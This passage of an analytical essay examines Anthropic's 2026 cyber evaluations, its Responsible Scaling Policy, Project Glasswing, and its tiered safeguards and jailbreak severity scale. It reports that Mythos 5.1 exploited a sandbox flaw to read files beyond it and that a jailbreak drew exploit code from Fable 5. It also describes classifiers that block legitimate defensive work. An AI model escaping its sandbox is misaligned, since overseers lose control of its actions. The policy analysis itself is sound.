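An average of 10.75 out of 16 is 67%, so the 78% in the next column presumably counts a flag if the model found it in any of three tries. Both columns rank the models in the same order. The large gap is between Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

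ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, and the patch shows where to look. It measures how well a model can attack people who have not yet installed the fix, which is a real danger but a different one from zero-days. CyScenarioBench comes closer to a whole attack, and Mythos 5 failed nearly two-thirds of its runs. Anthropic could therefore still point to failures on CyScenarioBench, which it could no longer do on Cybench.

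### The cards from summer and autumn

In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, Anthropic reported four cyber evaluations. It said the model was not optimised for cyber and was significantly less capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that any cyber skill the model showed probably came from its general abilities.

Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model is weaker at cyber attacks partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This qualifies the claim that hacking skill arrives with better coding, since a developer seems able to limit that skill to some extent, even if it may not be able to prevent it.

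The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the strongest cyber results of any model Anthropic had released. Anthropic found that these results matched or exceeded those of Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its capability tests, kept ExploitBench, the Firefox test and the search through open-source projects, and added ExploitGym. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym has 898 real flaws in browser, operating system and other software, with the standard defences switched off. Its creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of them can be exploited in the intended way, so a score of about 65% might be close to perfect.

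The September card also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cyber evaluations, which it had described in an earlier publication, had made it less certain how its models behave. Cyber evaluations can therefore affect assessments under the Responsible Scaling Policy through what a model does on its own initiative, even though the policy does not count the help a model could give a hacker. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

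### The results against the 2024 definition

In 2024, Anthropic promised to watch for the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Mythos Preview is the first model for which the published evidence covers most of that description.

The best evidence on whether the model can "significantly enhance" cyber attacks comes from the engineers who woke up to a working exploit, but these are a few anecdotes about people who could already program. Anthropic again measured how much the model helped people with biology, but reported no such trial for cyber.

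AISI's results meet the "automate" part for small, undefended networks. Once inside, the model carried out the whole attack without a person choosing the steps.

The zero-day exploits are *sophisticated* by any ordinary standard, since experts had missed some of the flaws for decades. The range attacks are long but less sophisticated. Anthropic described the outside testers' ranges as full of common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords.

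*Destructive* remains the least tested word. In Anthropic's own tests, a model succeeds by copying a secret, crashing a program or taking control of it. Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial controls, comes closest to a destructive attack, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it three times. Nobody has published a test of whether a model could cause lasting, large-scale damage.

The results are easier to judge against the three examples in the definition. The four-flaw browser exploit, as Anthropic describes it, closely fits "zero-day exploit chains". Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest worry from its internal tests was the model's ability to build "complete end-to-end attack chains", a phrase very close to the 2024 wording.

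Complex malware, the second example, is still largely unmeasured. AISI's advanced challenges include unpacking disguised malware, but that is an analyst's skill and does not show that a model can write malware. AISI's range only partly measures extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. It tests how extensive an intrusion is but not how hard it is to detect, because a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one.

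Anthropic offered these as examples of the ability, so a model should not need all three. On that reading, Mythos Preview very probably met the definition by April 2026, and so did Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did at least as well on Anthropic's tests. The best argument against this is that the policy dealt with catastrophes, and no test has shown that these models can defeat a well-defended target, let alone cause a disaster. But the entry described an ability that might call for stronger safeguards, and did not require proof that a catastrophe would follow.

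Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber entry to judge its models against. The closest Anthropic has come to such a judgement is in its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where it wrote that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It cannot have meant a threshold in the policy, which has none for cyber, or Tier 2 of the compliance framework, because it had put Mythos 5 in Tier 1.

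A model in Tier 1 can still meet the 2024 definition. Tier 2 requires a model to run whole operations alone, while the 2024 definition also covered a model that significantly helped a human attacker.

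## How did Anthropic restrict cyber-capable models without a threshold?

Anthropic restricted its most cyber-capable models mainly by limiting who could use them and automatically blocking dangerous requests. The Responsible Scaling Policy required very little of this. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to just over fifty organisations but did not release it to the public. In June, it released the next model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, it withdrew both because of a US government order.

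### Usage rules and monitoring in 2025

The ASL-2 standard already required Anthropic to detect misuse and enforce its Usage Policy, but left most of the details to the company. Anthropic (2025) added a section to the Usage Policy, effective 15 September 2025, that bans malicious attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure. It did so because its models had become much better at acting on their own and its March 2025 threat report had shown risks such as malware creation. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that customers could still look for vulnerabilities with proper consent. Anthropic chose to make the ban broader than the Responsible Scaling Policy required, since that policy only obliged it to restrict uses that could do severe harm.

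In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and said it had improved its misuse classifiers in response. In a later threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and argues that AI adds more danger by speeding up every stage of an attack than by building exploits.

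Anthropic later restricted cyber misuse with methods it had first planned mainly for CBRN weapons. Its non-binding plan for ASL-3 safeguards, published in October 2024, had four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks. An organisation that wanted looser safeguards would have to be trustworthy and have a beneficial purpose. The CBRN threshold required Anthropic to build these safeguards, so it already had methods it could apply to cyber.

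### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

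The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected this to include penetration testing, in which people look for a system's flaws by attacking it with the owner's permission. It asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

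In *Project Glasswing*, part of an online summary of the system card, hugobowne writes that Anthropic monitored the partners but did not block their requests. The protection therefore depended heavily on choosing the right partners. A dishonest employee at a partner could have got an exploit from the model before anyone reviewed the conversation.

Anthropic said it limited the release of Mythos Preview because other developers would soon have similar models, and some might not deploy them safely. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had such safeguards.

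In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, which brought the total to around 200 in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026), a technology news site, cited a Financial Times report that they included Samsung and NATO. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic said in the system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the limited release. The 2024 clause directing Anthropic to consider tiered access and phased deployment had lapsed six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also did not cite its legal compliance framework in the announcement as a reason for restricting the release.

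Version 3.1 of the policy had taken effect five days earlier. In it, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development or take other measures even when the policy did not require them, and said this had already been true under version 3.0. The clarification fits what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it allowed the company to hold a model back without requiring it to.

The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changed its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on a mirror of the LessWrong forum, argues that this discussion came too late. Anthropic's own announcement partly supports this claim, since it mentions that many partners had already used Mythos for several weeks. But the rule concerned publication, so breaking it would not mean that giving anyone access violated the policy.

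### What Claude Fable 5 blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. It trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests and analysed past use for patterns of misuse. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

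The most important layer was a set of classifiers that send possibly harmful cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In early July, Anthropic published the four categories it uses to sort requests. Two of them are dual-use, meaning the same work can help attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, evading detection, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
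| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

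Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding security flaws that other widely available models would miss, and is more willing to let it find easier ones. It reasons that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and responsibly report ordinary flaws. This applies the 2024 argument about defensive use, but only to some skills. Anthropic still blocks the model from building exploits, because it thinks the risk is too high when it does not know who is asking.

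The table covers all three examples in the 2024 definition and is far more precise. By July 2026, Anthropic had largely answered its 2024 question of which safeguards suited cyber operations. It still had not published a rule for when a model needs those safeguards, because the categories apply to requests rather than models.

Anthropic also blocked many requests that it believed were probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who slips slightly past the classifiers will often get only harmless help. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

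The Responsible Scaling Policy required none of these cyber safeguards. Anthropic chose to add them, and it also chose to limit Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

On 12 June, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. It did this through export controls, which legally restrict sharing sensitive technology with foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

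The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued the same day, that the order gave no details of the security concern. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

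Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic has the most to gain from that conclusion, and neither the letter nor Anthropic's accounts of it contains a detailed case from the government for its order.

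The blogger thezvi took a similar view to Anthropic's, treating it as obvious in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that determined experts can jailbreak any model and that Fable 5 would fix a user's code if asked.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

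This suspension did not result from the Responsible Scaling Policy or from Anthropic's own caution. Afterwards, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

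### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic thought the dispute showed that developers and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

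- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- *Breadth*: how many different attack tasks it works on;
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. It cannot lower that level, but it can raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has produced a severe new flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

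Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this reasoning, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be CJS-0 or close to it. The rule is sensible, since blocking one model does little good if many others give the same answer. It also serves the interests of Anthropic, which had recently had to withdraw both models from its customers over a finding of this kind.

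The larger difficulty is that the baseline changes as other companies release models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Once they did, even a jailbreak that fully unlocked Fable 5 could get a low score for capability gain. Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out this comparison by excluding other companies' models from the baseline.

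Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity. This is the closest it has come to a published cyber trigger with a fixed response. However, the promise applies when safeguards fail and does not determine which models need them.

### Access for security professionals

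Anthropic tested its cyber classifiers on weaker models before it released Fable 5. In April, it said it would introduce the classifiers with its next Opus model, and that security professionals whose work they interrupted could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, dates the program's launch to mid-April.

At first, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved users could do high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but plainly malicious work stayed blocked for everyone.

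In August, Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Business customers could have the model scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested fixes, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They could not give it other instructions, such as a request for an exploit. Anthropic also planned to put the model inside other companies' security products on similar terms, and it set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

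When Anthropic released its next pair of models on 1 September, it again made Fable generally available and limited Mythos to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. On 6 October, it replaced the verification programme's single level with three tiers, which also covered Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood in early December.

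| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but slower because of high demand |
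| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

At every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion. Organisations must also protect their accounts, with stricter requirements at higher tiers. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires logins that resist phishing and bans long-lived access keys, which a thief could reuse. Anthropic reviews each new application for Specialized Access with the US government, but it moved existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new review for current models.

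These rules opened Mythos models to far more people than in April. By December, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply to use the newest one, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for defensive work. Only organisations could apply for the tiers that permit exploit development. Anthropic had also released the same model to the public with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires none of these tiers. The *Usage Policy* has mentioned the verification programme since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. But the *Usage Policy* says only that Anthropic "may offer" such programmes, so the company could end them without breaking either policy.

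### Defenders who were refused help

The restrictions also stopped legitimate work. When Fable 5 returned in July, it blocked penetration testing and bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Professionals could not apply for an exemption because the verification programme did not yet cover the model, but they could apply to use Opus 4.8 with fewer blocks. Mythos 5 was open only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners.

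The cyber classifier caused some people trouble even with ordinary engineering. In June, yurukusa (2026), a programmer who maintains a free safety tool for Claude Code, collected complaints about the classifier and listed legitimate work it can wrongly flag as abuse, such as installing software on one's own circuit boards and auditing one's own systems. The page is a users' guide, not a survey, so it doesn't measure how often this happened.

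AppSec Santa, by contrast, reports having defensive research blocked one morning and getting approval through the verification programme that afternoon. The two accounts are compatible because the classifiers initially react to the request and cannot identify who is making it.

Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep interrupting some approved ones. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page from October lists further grounds for refusing an organisation. Anthropic might be unable to confirm what the organisation does, or might fear that somebody could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are understandable, but a hospital's security contractor could be refused just because of the country it is in, while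 criminals who use other companies' models would be unaffected.

A cyber threshold would not have removed these drawbacks, because an ASL-3 standard for cyber would also have required strong blocks and probably the same kind of vetting. But a threshold might have led Anthropic to build the vetting system earlier, so that professionals did not have to wait until October to apply for access to a Mythos model.

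### Was a threshold necessary?

On one reading, Anthropic managed well without a threshold. It held back its strongest model though no rule required it to, and it used the two measures named in the 2024 entry, tiered access and phased deployment. The safeguards on Fable 5 were also much like those an ASL-3 cyber threshold would have required. Anthropic could adjust them as it learned, without first rewriting a policy.

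The disclosed misuse cases slightly support this reading, since the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos or Fable. But few people had access to Mythos, Fable 5 had been public for only part of the period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected. The cases also show that attackers did harm with models Anthropic had made generally available.

The other reading is that Anthropic's restraint depended on its leaders' judgement, and they could have decided differently. OpenAI faced similar risks that April and chose a wider release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported the company's plan to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools after verifying their identities. Access was still restricted, and this may even have been the better choice for defenders, but it shows that the danger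 alone did not determine how narrow a release had to be.

Anthropic's decision to relax the limits is harder to check than its decision to impose them. In early June, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It had good evidence for the change, since government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But it had not published a standard for "sufficient" beforehand, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met one or the company had just decided they were good enough.

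I find the second reading of the policy more convincing, though the first describes what happened in April fairly well. Anthropic held back one model when it believed it was ahead, which is weak evidence of what it would do once several rivals sold similar models without restrictions. Anthropic would then lose more by holding back, and doing so would protect the public less. A threshold would probably not have changed the April decision, but it would have required Anthropic to justify the June release against a standard it had set before it knew how much it wanted to sell the model.
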